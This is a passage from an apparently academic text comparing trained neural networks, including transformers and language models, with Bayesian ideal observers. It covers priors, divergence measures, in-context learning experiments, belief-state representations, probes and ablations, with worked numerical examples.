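A more ambitious approach is to find one prior that would work in any environment. Ray Solomonoff proposed such a prior in 1964. It treats each bit of a program for a universal computer, which can run any program, as a fair coin flip. A particular program of l bits then has probability 2^−l, so a program 10 bits shorter is about 1,000 times as probable. The ideal learner predicts with a mixture of all possible programs, weighted by these probabilities and updated by Bayes' rule.

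If an l-bit program produced the observed sequence, the mixture gives that sequence a probability of at least 2^−l, because the program alone contributes that much. The learner's total log loss is therefore at most l bits. If the program is 100 bits long, the total loss is at most 100 bits, however long the sequence continues.

This is a link between simplicity and good prediction, but the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, we can always replace an encoding that makes a hypothesis short with one that makes it long. On a different universal computer, the shortest program for the same sequence might have 10,100 bits. The guarantee would be useless for the first 10,100 binary symbols, since a learner that gave both symbols equal probability would lose only one bit on each. Nothing in the sequence determines which computer to use,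 so choosing one amounts to assuming which patterns are likely.

No program can calculate Solomonoff's mixture exactly, but by the argument for the coins, training a network on the outputs of randomly chosen programs would push it towards an approximation. A network trained on photographs has not had that training, so to explain its success this way, we would need evidence that its inductive bias resembles Solomonoff's prior for a computer chosen in advance.

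### Direct fit

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) argue in *Direct-fit to nature* that neither brains nor artificial networks need to learn the process that generates their data. With enough parameters and examples, both can succeed by interpolation, estimating the answer for a new case from the answers for similar cases.

In one experiment, a network with about 180,600 parameters was trained on 10,000 noisy points from a sine wave, with x between −5 and 5. On new points in that range, it did as well as the true sine function. Outside the range it failed badly, so it had not learned the general rule. The same network was then trained on data from −15 to 15 that followed the sine wave only in the middle and an arbitrary random path elsewhere. This time it predicted new points accurately across the whole range, while a model that assumed a sine wave would have failed.

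They explain the random-label result in a similar way. Pictures of cats resemble one another, so the true labels of similar pictures help predict the label of a new one, while random labels don't. Besides a structured world, they think direct fit requires wide and dense sampling, a network with many dimensions, a suitable training objective, and regularization, which they describe as imposing a prior.

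Interpolation can come close to the ideal without using an explicit prior or likelihood. Suppose a network estimates the distance in a new photograph by copying the measured distance from the most similar training photograph. Suppose the data are so dense that the true distances in the two photographs vary independently around the same posterior mean, with variance V. The ideal observer's expected squared error is V. The network's is 2V because the copied distance also varies. If the network instead averages the distances from 100 equally similar photographs, its expected squared error is 1.01V.

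Direct fit is therefore a serious challenge to the strong thesis, because it explains why the network's estimates are accurate in terms of the density of the data and the regularity of the world. The ideal observer is still useful for the separate question of why the remaining error is V and not zero.

The weak point of the direct-fit account is its reliance on the word "similar". Two photographs of different cats may have very different pixels, while a cat and a dog against the same background may have similar ones. Inception and the perceptron were trained on the same pictures, but Inception generalized much better, so dense data can't be the whole explanation. The account must also explain why the network treats the right cases as similar, which raises the question of inductive bias again.

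In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, the philosopher David Freeborn (2026) takes a position between direct fit and learning a general rule. Freeborn accepts that networks are elaborate curve fitters but argues that they often capture real regularities that compress the data and support prediction. In Freeborn's view, this knowledge is usually "fractured", made up of many locally reliable pieces instead of a few general principles.

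### When optimization answers a "why" question

Some neuroscientists use trained networks to explain features of the brain. In *Using artificial neural networks to ask 'why' questions of minds and brains* (2023), Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs propose training a network on a task that people perform and checking whether it develops the same characteristics as people. If it does, those characteristics may result from the task. They report successes in vision and hearing.

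Cao and Yamins (2021) argue in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* that if all good solutions to a task are alike, the task explains why a successful system has the features they share. If good solutions differ widely, the one we observe may be an accident of history, and there is no "why" to find. They note that networks trained to recognize objects predict the activity of neurons in several visual areas of the monkey brain, although the training used no neural data. These networks predicted the activity better than untrained networks and some ideal-observer models did. Cao and Yamins take this as evidence that object recognition is demanding enough to force brains and networks towards similar solutions.

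Cao and Yamins call the underlying idea the contravariance principle: the harder a task is, the fewer systems can perform it. Many different networks can distinguish two simple shapes on a grey background, but far fewer can sort real photographs into 1,000 categories. Cao and Yamins define one task as harder than another if every solution to it also solves the other, and they admit that this makes the principle a tautology. The random-label experiment shows that when we apply the principle, the task has to include success on new cases. Memorizing thousands of arbitrary labels sounds hard, but it doesn't constrain a network's answers to new pictures.

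Explanation by optimization is also a weaker claim than explanation by an ideal observer because, as Cao and Yamins stress, a system can be optimized for a task without being optimal at it. The log-loss proof shows how close to optimal a network must be before the objective largely determines its answers. If its expected log loss on new car photographs is within 0.005 of the minimum, a standard inequality guarantees that its probabilities differ from the true posteriors by at most 0.05 on average. Any two networks that meet this standard must give similar probabilities, whatever their architecture. Accuracy constrains the probabilities much less, because outputs of 0.55 and 0.99 for a blurred background both lead to the answer "model".

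The proof also helps meet Danks and Eberhardt's demand that a norm help cause the behaviour it explains. Since the entropy is fixed, any training step that lowers the expected log loss brings the network closer to the ideal by the same amount. Training can therefore favour behaviour because it is closer to the ideal, even if nobody knows what the ideal is. This works only to the extent that lowering the loss on the training sample also lowers it on new cases.

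Researchers can't rerun evolution, but they can retrain a network from different starting parameters, or with a different architecture, and see which features remain. Inception and the perceptron were trained on the same CIFAR10 task and both scored perfectly on the training pictures, but Inception classified about 86% of new pictures correctly and the perceptron about 52%. Optimization for the task therefore can't fully explain either result.

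## Measuring how far a trained network falls short of the ideal

The test scores of Inception and the perceptron don't show how much better a network could do, because nobody has derived the ideal observer for CIFAR10. When researchers can derive the ideal observer for a task, they can measure a network's shortfall, usually with efficiency for detection tasks and the Kullback–Leibler divergence for networks that output probabilities.

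### Efficiency of a trained detector

Take again the tone that adds 1 unit to each of four samples, in noise with a standard deviation of 1. The ideal observer weights the samples equally and has a d′ of 2. Suppose training leaves a simple network with weights of 1, 1, 1 and 0. The tone then raises the network's total by 3 on average, and the noise in the total has a standard deviation of √3. The network's d′ is 3/√3, or 1.73, and its efficiency is (1.73/2)² = 75%. For any weights wᵢ and any tone sᵢ in noise of this kind,

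η = (Σ wᵢsᵢ)² / (Σ wᵢ² × Σ sᵢ²)

Efficiency is 100% only when the weights are proportional to the tone. Weight on a sample that contains no tone lowers efficiency because it adds only noise to the total.

Accuracy shows the network's shortfall less clearly. The ideal observer is right 84% of the time and the network 81%. With a tone three times as strong, both are right more than 99% of the time, although the network still fails to use a quarter of the evidence. So researchers need to test detectors with faint signals. A network with many layers has no single set of weights to put into the formula, but researchers can calculate its d′ from its hit and false-alarm rates, as they do for a person.

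### Divergence in bits

After three heads in four flips of a coin from the uniform collection, the ideal probability of another head is 2/3. A network that copies the observed frequency predicts 3/4. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence between the two predictions is

⅔ log₂(⅔ / ¾) + ⅓ log₂(⅓ / ¼) = −0.113 + 0.138 = 0.025 bits

This is the network's expected extra log loss on the next flip. It is also an extra code length, because a compression program that used the network's predictions to store many such flips would need about one extra bit for every 40.

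The divergence depends on the order of the two predictions in the formula. After four heads in a row, the ideal probability of another head is 5/6, and the network that copies frequencies predicts 1, so its divergence from the ideal is infinite. Swapping the two predictions gives only 0.26 bits.

Some researchers compare entropies instead, which shows whether a network is as uncertain as it should be but can miss a serious mistake. A network that gives heads a probability of 1/3 when the ideal is 2/3 has the right entropy, 0.918 bits, but its divergence from the ideal is 0.33 bits.

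Every divergence also depends on the specification. A network that predicts 2/3 has a divergence of zero for the uniform collection, but 0.085 bits for the mixture of fair and two-headed coins, where the ideal prediction is 1/2.

### Perceptual networks with a known ideal

In 2017 Emin Orhan and Wei Ji Ma trained generic networks on nine common laboratory tasks, including combining two cues. The feedback gave only the correct answers, not probabilities or the reliability of each cue, but the networks still came close to optimal performance. To combine cues that well, a network has to give more weight to whichever cue is more reliable on that trial, as people did in Ernst and Banks's experiment. The result fits the proof that the posterior mean minimizes squared error, since that proof requires only correct answers as feedback.

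Fabian Reith and Brian Wandell found a less uniform match in 2020, when they compared a convolutional network with the ideal observer for detecting faint patterns in noise. The network matched the ideal's sensitivity for regular stripes and faces but fell far short for some complex textures. The ideal observer for a known pattern computes little more than a weighted sum, so the difficulty of that computation can't explain the difference. A network's efficiency with one pattern is therefore poor evidence of its efficiency with another, even with the same architecture and training method.

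### Networks that stand in for an unknown ideal

Nobody can write down the likelihood of every sound that a spoken word might produce in a noisy room. For such tasks, Kell and McDermott suggest in *Deep neural network models of sensory systems* using a trained network as a stand-in for the ideal observer. As Kanwisher and colleagues do, the researcher then compares the network with people, whose behaviour was not used to train it.

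In one example, a network searched images with a movable grid of sensors, and training adjusted the position and width of each sensor. The grid developed a sharp centre and a coarse surround, like a primate's retina. When the network could also zoom, which primates can't do, this arrangement did not appear. This supports the idea that a retina with a sharp centre is a good solution for an eye that can move but not zoom.

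In 2022, Andrew Francl and Josh McDermott applied the same reasoning to hearing. They gave a network simulated human ears and trained it to locate sounds in a virtual world with echoes and background noise. The trained network reproduced many features of human hearing, such as a tendency to rely on the beginnings of sounds. Networks trained in worlds without echoes, without noise or without natural sounds behaved less like people. This comparison is informative because it connects human habits to particular features of the environment.

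Networks trained on a task are, in Kell and McDermott's words, "usually not provably optimal". If a researcher treats such a network as the ideal because it was trained on the task, its efficiency is 100% by definition, and it is circular to explain its success by saying that it matches the ideal.

A network used in place of the ideal observer can still give an upper bound on a person's efficiency. If the network has a d′ of 1.8 and a person with the same evidence has a d′ of 0.9, the person's efficiency is at most 25%, because the true ideal is at least as good as the network. The network's own efficiency remains unknown.

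If people and a network make similar mistakes, they may both be near the optimum, or they may share a limitation. Kell and McDermott think these possibilities are hard to separate without other kinds of model that perform as well as people. The similarity also depends on whether one compares categories or individual images, because networks and people tend to confuse the same categories of object but make errors on different images. A researcher could test the method on tasks with a known ideal, although Reith and Wandell's results with textures show that a network can pass that test for one set of patterns and fail it for another.

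### Small sequence models with an exact posterior

Sequence prediction allows a stricter comparison because researchers can write the program that generates the data. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) use set-ups they call "Bayesian wind tunnels", where each sequence comes from a new problem, there are too many possible problems to memorize, and the researchers can calculate the exact posterior at every step.

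In one task, a secret code pairs each of 20 symbols with a different partner, so there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible codes. The network sees the pairs one at a time and has to predict the next symbol's partner. The ideal gives equal probability to every partner that hasn't yet appeared, so its entropy falls from 4.32 bits at the start to 1 bit when two partners remain. The entropy of a transformer with 2.67 million parameters differed from the ideal's by an average of 0.003 bits.

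Another task used a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. Each sequence came from a new process with five states and five symbols, and began with a description of that process's probabilities. After each symbol, the ideal observer updates its probabilities for the hidden state and then allows for the state's next random move. On sequences of 20 steps, the length used in training, the transformer's average entropy error was 0.000075 bits.

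Because entropies can match even when predictions differ, Agarwal and colleagues also measured the divergence. They report 0.00082 nats (about 0.0012 bits) for new symbols in the code task and 0.00011 nats (about 0.00016 bits) in the hidden Markov task. They also report that an average of 1.8% of the probability was misplaced in the hidden Markov task, which is inconsistent with a divergence of 0.00011 nats because at most 0.74% could then be misplaced. If the 1.8% is right, the divergence must be at least 0.0009 bits. That minimum is still far below the 0.025 bits in the coin example.

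When the researchers then gave the transformer longer sequences, its average error rose to 0.0125 bits over 30 steps and 0.0288 bits over 50. Agarwal and colleagues call this increase smooth and take it as strong evidence that the transformer learned a general updating rule. But if the first 20 steps were as accurate as before, the error on steps 21 to 30 must have averaged about 0.037 bits, some 500 times the error within the training length. The transformer was still much more accurate than a plain feedforward network, whose error was about 0.4 bits at both 20 and 50 steps. So its procedure still works on longer sequences, but much less precisely.

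They also compared four architectures. The LSTM and Mamba both read a sequence one step at a time and keep a running summary of it, but in Mamba, a newer design, the current input has more control over what the summary keeps. The MLP is a plain feedforward network. Another task tested whether a network could recall the partner of a given cue from a list of pairs. The table shows average entropy errors for the two prediction tasks and accuracy for recall.

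| Architecture | Secret code | Hidden Markov model | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 bits | 0.049 bits | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 bits | 0.024 bits | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 bits | 0.411 bits | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 bits | 0.40 bits | chance level |

The LSTM tracks the code almost as well as the transformer, because this only requires storing which partners have appeared. But it does no better than the MLP on the hidden Markov task, where the probabilities must change at every step. All four architectures had the same training objective, so the objective alone doesn't bring a network close to the ideal.

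The ranking of the successful architectures is less certain. Mamba beats the transformer in the hidden Markov column, but that transformer was chosen to match the other networks in size. The version tuned for the task had an error about 650 times smaller. Agarwal and colleagues say their results show what each architecture achieved under standard training and don't establish limits on what it could achieve.

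### Adapting to an unknown prior

The test problems in these experiments came from the same distribution as the training problems. In *Universal priors*, Cannella, Teh and colleagues (2026) ask why a network trained on one invented distribution can do well on data from many others.

Suppose an insurer knows how many accidents each of n drivers had last year and wants to estimate each driver's underlying rate. If every driver has a rate of 1 a year, the best estimate for a driver with three accidents is 1. If half the drivers have a rate of 0 and half a rate of 2, the best estimate for the same driver is 2. The average rate is 1 in both populations, but about 37% of drivers have no accidents in the first and about 57% in the second, so the insurer can use the other drivers' records to help tell which population it has. Statisticians call this problem empirical Bayes because the prior has to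 come from the data.

The regret is the extra squared error compared with an estimator that knows the true distribution of rates. Cannella and colleagues analyse a simple training program. For each batch, it picks a few possible rates at random between 0 and some maximum, gives them random weights, and generates n drivers from the mixture. They prove that the Bayes-optimal predictor for these batches has a regret of at most

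C log³ n / (n (log log n)²)

for every distribution of rates up to the maximum, where C doesn't depend on n. The best possible worst-case regret is smaller by only a factor of about log n.

The proof relies on the training program giving enough probability to mixtures close to every possible distribution. As the number of drivers grows, the posterior concentrates around the true distribution, and each estimate approaches the one an estimator with the right prior would give. So an observer can be nearly ideal in an environment that nobody specified in advance, if its prior is broad enough and it has enough evidence to narrow that prior.

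The same framework covers lists longer than those used in training. A transformer that ignores the order of the drivers bases each estimate on that driver's count and the proportions of the different counts in the whole list. If it trained on lists of 100 drivers and receives 200 with the same proportions, its estimates don't change. In effect, each driver has the weight of half an observation, but the posterior still centres on the right distribution.

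The theorem is about the Bayes-optimal predictor. Cannella and colleagues assume that a trained transformer comes close to it, and they support this with numerical experiments. They also prove that a finite number of training batches is enough, but the number their proof requires grows faster than any power of n.

### A transformer that did better by missing its training ideal

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when training includes only a limited number of problems. Each problem is a set of eight weights, and the target is the weighted sum of eight inputs plus noise with variance 0.25. A transformer sees up to 16 examples from one problem and predicts the target for each new input. Before training, the researchers drew M sets of weights from a Gaussian distribution,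 and every training sequence used one of these sets.

This creates two ideals. The ideal for the training set knows the M problems and averages their weights according to how well each fits the examples. The ideal for the Gaussian treats every set of weights as possible. It is a standard method called ridge regression, which for a single weight and noise variance σ² gives

ŵ = Σ xᵢyᵢ / (Σ xᵢ² + σ²)

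Suppose there is one weight, w, and the training set contains only problems with w = 1 or w = −1. After a single example with x = 1 and y = 1, the training-set ideal estimates the weight as 0.999, and ridge regression estimates it as 0.8. If the true weight is 1, the training-set ideal is more accurate. Now take a new problem with w = 0.4 and 16 examples, all with x = 1 and with targets that average 0.4. Ridge regression gives 6.4 / 16.25, or 0.39. The training-set ideal gives 1.00, because it allows only the weights 1 and −1, and 1 fits better. More examples like these would move its estimate even closer to 1.

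The training-set ideal has the lowest squared error on the training distribution. With up to about 64 training problems, the transformer matched that ideal, performing optimally on those problems and badly on new ones. With more problems it moved away from the training-set ideal. With tens of thousands it matched ridge regression and solved new problems about as well as possible, but its loss on the training problems was higher than the minimum.

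The researchers also varied the number of sequences per problem. Below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ problems (16,384 and 32,768), more sequences moved the transformer towards the training-set ideal. Above the threshold, more sequences moved it towards ridge regression, even though the transformer had more chances to learn the individual problems.

Raventós and colleagues tested whether the transformer simply hadn't finished training. They trained a smaller transformer, which had a lower threshold, for four times as long, and the threshold did not move. They also tested whether the transformer had memorized the training problems only roughly, by replacing each problem in the training-set ideal with a small cloud of similar ones. The transformer still did better than this blurred ideal on new problems, even with the amount of blur that helped the ideal most. In another experiment, they drew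 the problems' weights from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. Above the threshold, the transformer again learned the optimal method for the distribution that had produced the problems.

### Which ideal explains the success

The result of Raventós and colleagues refutes the obvious normative explanation of a network's reliability on new problems, which is that the network comes close to the ideal for the problems it was trained on. With 2¹⁵ training problems, a network closer to that ideal would have been less reliable on new ones. Ranking networks only by their divergence from that ideal would therefore have favored the one that does worse on new problems.

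Choosing the ideal for the Gaussian restores the explanation. The transformer succeeds on new problems because it comes close to the best method for the distribution that produces them. The researchers specified the Gaussian before training and derived ridge regression from it, so this choice isn't an after-the-fact adjustment. The Laplace experiment also supports the explanation, because the transformer's behaviour changed with the ideal.

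However, the restored explanation shows only why the transformer's method works on new problems, not why training produced it. Danks and Eberhardt would ask whether the norm helped cause the behaviour. Lower training loss brings a network closer to the ideal for its training distribution. Here that ideal was not ridge regression, so something other than the loss, such as an inductive bias, must have kept the transformer near ridge regression.

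For a network trained on ordinary text or photographs, there is no program that specifies the wider distribution. If a researcher chose a distribution to fit the network's successes, the explanation would have the same weakness as one based on a prior chosen to fit people's illusions.

### When models memorize and when they generalize

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, try to predict whether a transformer will follow the memorizing predictor, which is ideal for the training set, or the generalizing predictor, which is ideal for the wider distribution. They trained transformers on linear regression, classification, and drawing coloured balls from urns.

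With two colours, the urn task is the same as the coin problem. The generalizing predictor is the ideal for the uniform collection, so after three heads in four flips it gives 0.67. If training used only two coins, with probabilities of heads of 0.2 and 0.6, the memorizing predictor gives 0.57. Wurgaft and colleagues describe the transformer's output as a weighted average of the two predictions, so equal weights would give 0.62.

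The weights depend on how long training has lasted and how many problems it includes. If N is the number of training steps, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the memorizing predictor is

γN^(1−α) ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

Here ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average loss on the training data is than the other predictor's. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the two predictors, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data each predictor needs, so K_M grows with the number of problems to remember. They fitted the constants α, β and γ to the transformers' predictions.

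Early in training N is small, so the complexity term dominates and the simpler, generalizing predictor has more weight. As N grows, the memorizing predictor's lower loss counts for more. For example, suppose γ = 1, α = 0.5, ΔL = 0.1 and the complexity term is 50. The two predictors then have equal weight when 0.1 × √N = 50, at 250,000 steps. If adding training problems doubled the complexity term to 100 and halved the loss advantage to 0.05, they would reach equal weight at 4 million steps, 16 times as late.

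The model fits very well, with an average R² of 0.97 for linear regression, an average rank correlation of 0.97 for the urn task, and an average agreement with the transformers of 0.92 for classification. These figures include combinations of training length and number of problems that the researchers had not used for fitting. The model also correctly predicted that the time before memorization takes over would grow faster than in proportion to the number of problems, although the last two measured times departed from the predicted curve.

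Wurgaft and colleagues disagree with Raventós and colleagues on one point, finding that transformers drift slowly towards memorizing even with very many problems. If they are right, a match with the wider ideal may be temporary, and a network's reliability on new problems depends partly on when training stops. But they add that the drift could take practically forever if there are so many problems that both predictors give similar answers.

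They conclude that the right question is under what assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. A transformer that generalizes isn't optimal for its training set, but it can count as optimal given a preference for simple predictors. This argument resembles the defence of Bayesian models of the mind and has the same limits. The researchers assumed the form of the preference and fitted its strength to the transformers' behaviour, so their predictions for new conditions are stronger evidence than the claim of optimality. They also considered only two predictors and tested the model only on sequences from the training problems.

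A loss–complexity trade-off may not be the only explanation. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) proposes that separate parts of a network memorize and generalize, and that each learns more slowly once the other has reduced the loss. Whether the network ends up memorizing or generalizing then depends on how fast each part learns. This theory comes from a simplified one-layer model and doesn't rule out limits on capacity as an explanation in other cases.

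### Do language models predict like a Bayesian?

Large language models were not trained on coin flips alone, but researchers can put a list of flips in the input and examine the predictions. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether such predictions satisfy the martingale property. When the order of the observations carries no information, a Bayesian predictor that receives no new evidence must give the same probabilities for the next observation as for any later one.

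After three heads in four flips, the ideal observer gives the fifth flip a 2/3 probability of heads. Its prediction for the sixth flip will be 5/7 if the fifth is heads and 4/7 if it is tails, so the average is 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3. If a network also gave the fifth flip a 2/3 probability of heads, but then predicted 0.8 after a head and 0.6 after a tail, its average prediction for the sixth flip would rise to 0.73 just because it had generated the fifth flip itself.

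This matters when someone uses a model to fill in missing data. In one of Falck and colleagues' examples, a drug company has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a language model to generate the rest. If the model violates the property, the drug's apparent success can depend on how many patients the model generates.

The tests covered Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models. Each model received 50 real coin flips and continued the sequence. When the continuations were 25 flips long, most results fell within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, with GPT-4 as the main exception. More fell outside it when the continuations were 100 flips long. With numbers from a Gaussian distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed with short descriptions of patients' symptoms and diseases.

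A related test measured how quickly a model's uncertainty about the coin falls as it sees more flips. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, it fell more slowly than it would under Bayesian inference. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

They acknowledge that small errors can accumulate over a long continuation. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it has a 22% chance of going wrong somewhere in 25 steps and a 63% chance in 100. They therefore kept most of their tests short. The failures with Gaussian numbers and patient descriptions are more serious evidence because they came from fairly short continuations.

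Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models violate the exact requirements but argue for measuring how much extra code length the violations cause. They show that if the data follow the Bayesian reference, a predictor's expected extra code length over a whole sequence equals the sum of its expected divergences at each step. Suppose a model predicts 0.60 when three heads and a tail come in one order and 0.73 when they come in another. A Bayesian would predict 2/3 for both orders. The model's inconsistency adds about 0.014 bits on average. A rule that always predicts the observed frequency, here 3/4, is perfectly consistent and even has the martingale property, but it adds 0.025 bits.

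Chlon and colleagues measured how far the predictions of two versions of the language model Qwen2.5 diverged from the Bayesian prediction. After 256 coin-like observations, the divergence was 0.020 bits for the smaller version and 0.011 bits for the larger. They had mixed each prediction with 1% of a uniform one to rule out infinite losses, so the figures don't describe the models' raw probabilities exactly.

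A model can use evidence inefficiently even when its divergence from the ideal is small in bits. After 256 flips, the ideal predictor loses only about 0.003 bits per flip from not knowing the coin's exact bias. The smaller model's divergence of 0.020 bits brings its total loss to about 0.023 bits per flip, roughly what the ideal predictor would lose after 32 flips. By that measure, the model predicts about as well as an ideal predictor that has seen an eighth as many flips.

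The two groups measured different things, so both results can be true. A model may predict the next observation nearly as well as a Bayesian would and still drift when it generates a hundred observations in a row. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) treats the drift as a practical problem and tries to filter out generated data that would break the Bayesian assumption. The drug company would need such a check, because a small divergence from the Bayesian prediction for the next patient doesn't guarantee an unbiased simulation of the next 50.

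## Checking whether the network computes what the ideal computes

A divergence close to zero shows that a network outputs nearly the right probabilities, but very different computations can produce the same probabilities. To find out which computation a network uses, researchers have to examine its activations, the numbers its units produce as it processes an input.

### Four programs for the same coin

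For the earlier uniform collection of coins, with sequences of ten flips, the ideal probability of heads on the next flip is (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2). At least four programs would output this probability before every flip.

A counting program stores the numbers of heads and tails and applies the formula. A posterior program stores a probability for every possible bias of the coin and updates them all with Bayes' rule. A lookup table has a row for each of the 1,023 histories that can precede one of the ten flips, with the right answer beside it. A running-average program stores only its latest prediction p and the number of flips so far, n. After each flip it moves p towards the result x, which is 1 for heads and 0 for tails:

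new p = p + (x − p) / (n + 3)

Starting from 1/2, a head moves the prediction to 1/2 + (1/2)/3 = 2/3, just as the formula requires.

Testing their predictions on ten-flip sequences can't distinguish these programs, but they differ in other ways. The lookup table has no row for a history of ten flips, so it can't predict the eleventh. After three heads in four flips, the posterior program could also report an 81% probability that the coin favours heads, but the other programs have no step that calculates this. If the collection changed to fair and two-headed coins, a programmer would need to change only the prior in the posterior program, but would have to replace the whole formula in the counting program.

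The ideal observer needs only the counts, and the 1,023 histories reduce to 55 pairs of counts. A network that stores only what it needs would therefore be in interchangeable states after any two histories with equal counts. The grid that Ortega and colleagues found in their network's memory fits this pattern.

Two states can give the same next prediction without being interchangeable. The ideal predicted probability of heads is 1/2 both before any flips and after one head and one tail. If the next flip is heads, it rises to 2/3 in the first case and 3/5 in the second.

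### Reading a quantity from activations

A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that researchers fit to predict some quantity from a network's activations. For the coin network, they could record the activations after many histories, find the weighted sum that best predicts the number of heads, and test it on new histories.

A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it. Suppose the lookup table stores each flip in its own memory cell, as 1 for heads and 0 for tails. A linear probe could then recover the number of heads perfectly by adding up the cells, even though the program itself never counts them.

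An unsuccessful probe is weak evidence too. Agarwal and colleagues used linear probes to predict the ideal observer's entropy from the final layers of the Mamba and LSTM networks they had trained on hidden Markov models. The probe explained 40% of the variance for Mamba and 0.4% for the LSTM, which fits the LSTM's failure at the task. But the entropy of Mamba's output was within 0.024 bits of the ideal's on average, so its final layer must contain much more information about the entropy, in a form that a linear probe can't decode.

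### Belief states as points in a triangle

Order matters in the output of a hidden Markov model, unlike in a series of coin flips, because the hidden state changes over time. Suppose a process has three hidden states, A, B and C. At each step, it prints the letter of its current state with probability 0.8 and each of the other letters with probability 0.1. Then it stays in the same state with probability 0.9 or moves to one of the others with probability 0.05 each.

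An observer's belief state is the probability it gives to each hidden state. At the start, each of the three states has probability 1/3. If the process prints "a", Bayes' rule gives 0.8 for A and 0.1 for each of the others. Allowing for a possible move between states changes these to 0.73, 0.135 and 0.135. If the process then prints "b", the same two steps give about 0.37 for A, 0.52 for B and 0.11 for the third state. If the letters had come in the opposite order, A would have 0.52 and B 0.37.

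Because the three probabilities add up to 1, each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Each point leads to three others, one for each possible next letter. The points an ideal observer can reach form a branching pattern, which for some processes is a fractal, containing copies of itself at smaller and smaller scales.

In 2024 Adam Shai and colleagues looked for this pattern inside transformers. They trained the networks only to predict the next symbol of a hidden Markov process, then fitted a linear map from the activations to the ideal observer's belief states. When they plotted the mapped activations, the fractal appeared. The training data contained no labels for the hidden states. A fractal is also a much more distinctive prediction than a single number such as entropy.

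For some processes, though, accurate predictions determine the belief state. In the example, the probability that the next letter is "a" equals 0.1 plus 0.7 times the probability of state A. A network with accurate probabilities for the three letters must therefore encode the whole belief state in some form, whatever method it uses.

Shai and colleagues also used a process in which different belief states can give the same prediction for the next digit. It generates two random binary digits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. Once an observer has worked out where each group of three begins, the first digit doesn't affect the prediction for the second, but the observer needs it to predict the third. The researchers could still recover the belief states from the network's activations, although the information was spread over several layers. This is stronger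 evidence because the activations distinguished histories that lead to the same next prediction.

### Comparing the updates

A network that follows the ideal observer should also update its state as the ideal observer does when it receives new evidence. One can test this by finding a map from the network's states to the ideal observer's and checking that it still gives the ideal observer's state after both receive another observation.

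In 2020 Vladimir Mikulik and colleagues made this kind of comparison with recurrent networks trained on many related problems. Some tasks required predictions, and others required repeated choices between options with unknown payoffs. The researchers found that the networks behaved much like Bayes-optimal agents, and that one system could approximately simulate the other, with its states standing in for the other's.

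The direction of the simulation matters. The coin lookup table can simulate the counting program, because each row corresponds to one pair of counts and adding a flip to the history changes those counts correctly. But the counting program can't simulate the table's states, because it doesn't record the order of the flips, and three heads and a tail could have come in four different orders. A simulation in both directions would show that the two systems keep the same distinctions.

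Agarwal and colleagues also swapped the labels of the hidden states in the description their transformer received. The transformer's error barely changed, which they take as a sign that it filters the evidence instead of attaching meaning to particular labels. But their training program drew every state's probabilities in the same way, so a relabelled process was as likely to occur in training as the original. Any network that does well on new processes should therefore do about equally well on relabelled ones.

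Even a network that represents belief states may not update them as the ideal observer does. The ideal observer works through the sequence in order, because each belief depends on the one before. A single attention layer, the part of a transformer that collects information from earlier positions, processes those positions in parallel. Mateusz Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) modified the equations for ideal prediction to fit this limit, so that attention performs only part of the Bayesian update. They used the modified equations to predict the attention pattern and the arrangement of activations in one-layer transformers. Further layers refined the result.

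The three-state example shows why a parallel update needs refining. An "a" raises the probability of A about 0.40 above 1/3 and lowers those of B and C by 0.20 each. One step later, with no new evidence, these effects shrink by 15%. If a network added the faded effect of "a" to the fresh effect of "b", it would get 0.47 for A, 0.56 for B and −0.03 for C. The most recent letter correctly has the most influence, but the probability of C can't be negative.

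The ideal observer is useful even where the network departs from it. The network's architecture explains the form of the departure, much as the eye's optics partly explain why a person performs worse than the ideal observer.

### Removing parts of the network

Researchers can test whether a network depends on a part by removing it. In the secret-code task, Agarwal and colleagues found that removing any one layer of the transformer increased its entropy error more than tenfold. They also removed attention heads, the units within a layer that collect information separately. One head in the first layer mattered far more than any other, while many later heads were partly redundant.

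The researchers propose that the first layer sets up a separate direction for each possible symbol, the middle layers rule out partners that have already appeared, and the last layers refine the probabilities. Attention did become more concentrated on the remaining possibilities in deeper layers, which fits this proposal. The evidence for separate directions is weaker. The directions for different symbols had an average overlap of 0.052, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means parallel. The researchers report an overlap of 0.082 for random vectors with 192 coordinates, but the expected value is only about 0.058, so the directions may be little more separate than random ones.

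A drop in performance after removing part of a network does not show what that part computes. Deleting the constant 2 from the denominator of the coin formula, for example, would change the prediction after three heads in four flips from 4/6 to 4/4. This would ruin the program's predictions, even though the constant carries no information about the flips.

A lack of damage also doesn't show that the network ignores the information, since there may be another copy. In *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) tried to intervene on an uncertainty signal in a language model, but the possibility of another copy complicates their results. They gave language models prompts containing up to eight labelled words, such as "happy is positive", followed by another word to label. They then compared each model's uncertainty with that of a Bayesian predictor that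 started from a uniform prior.

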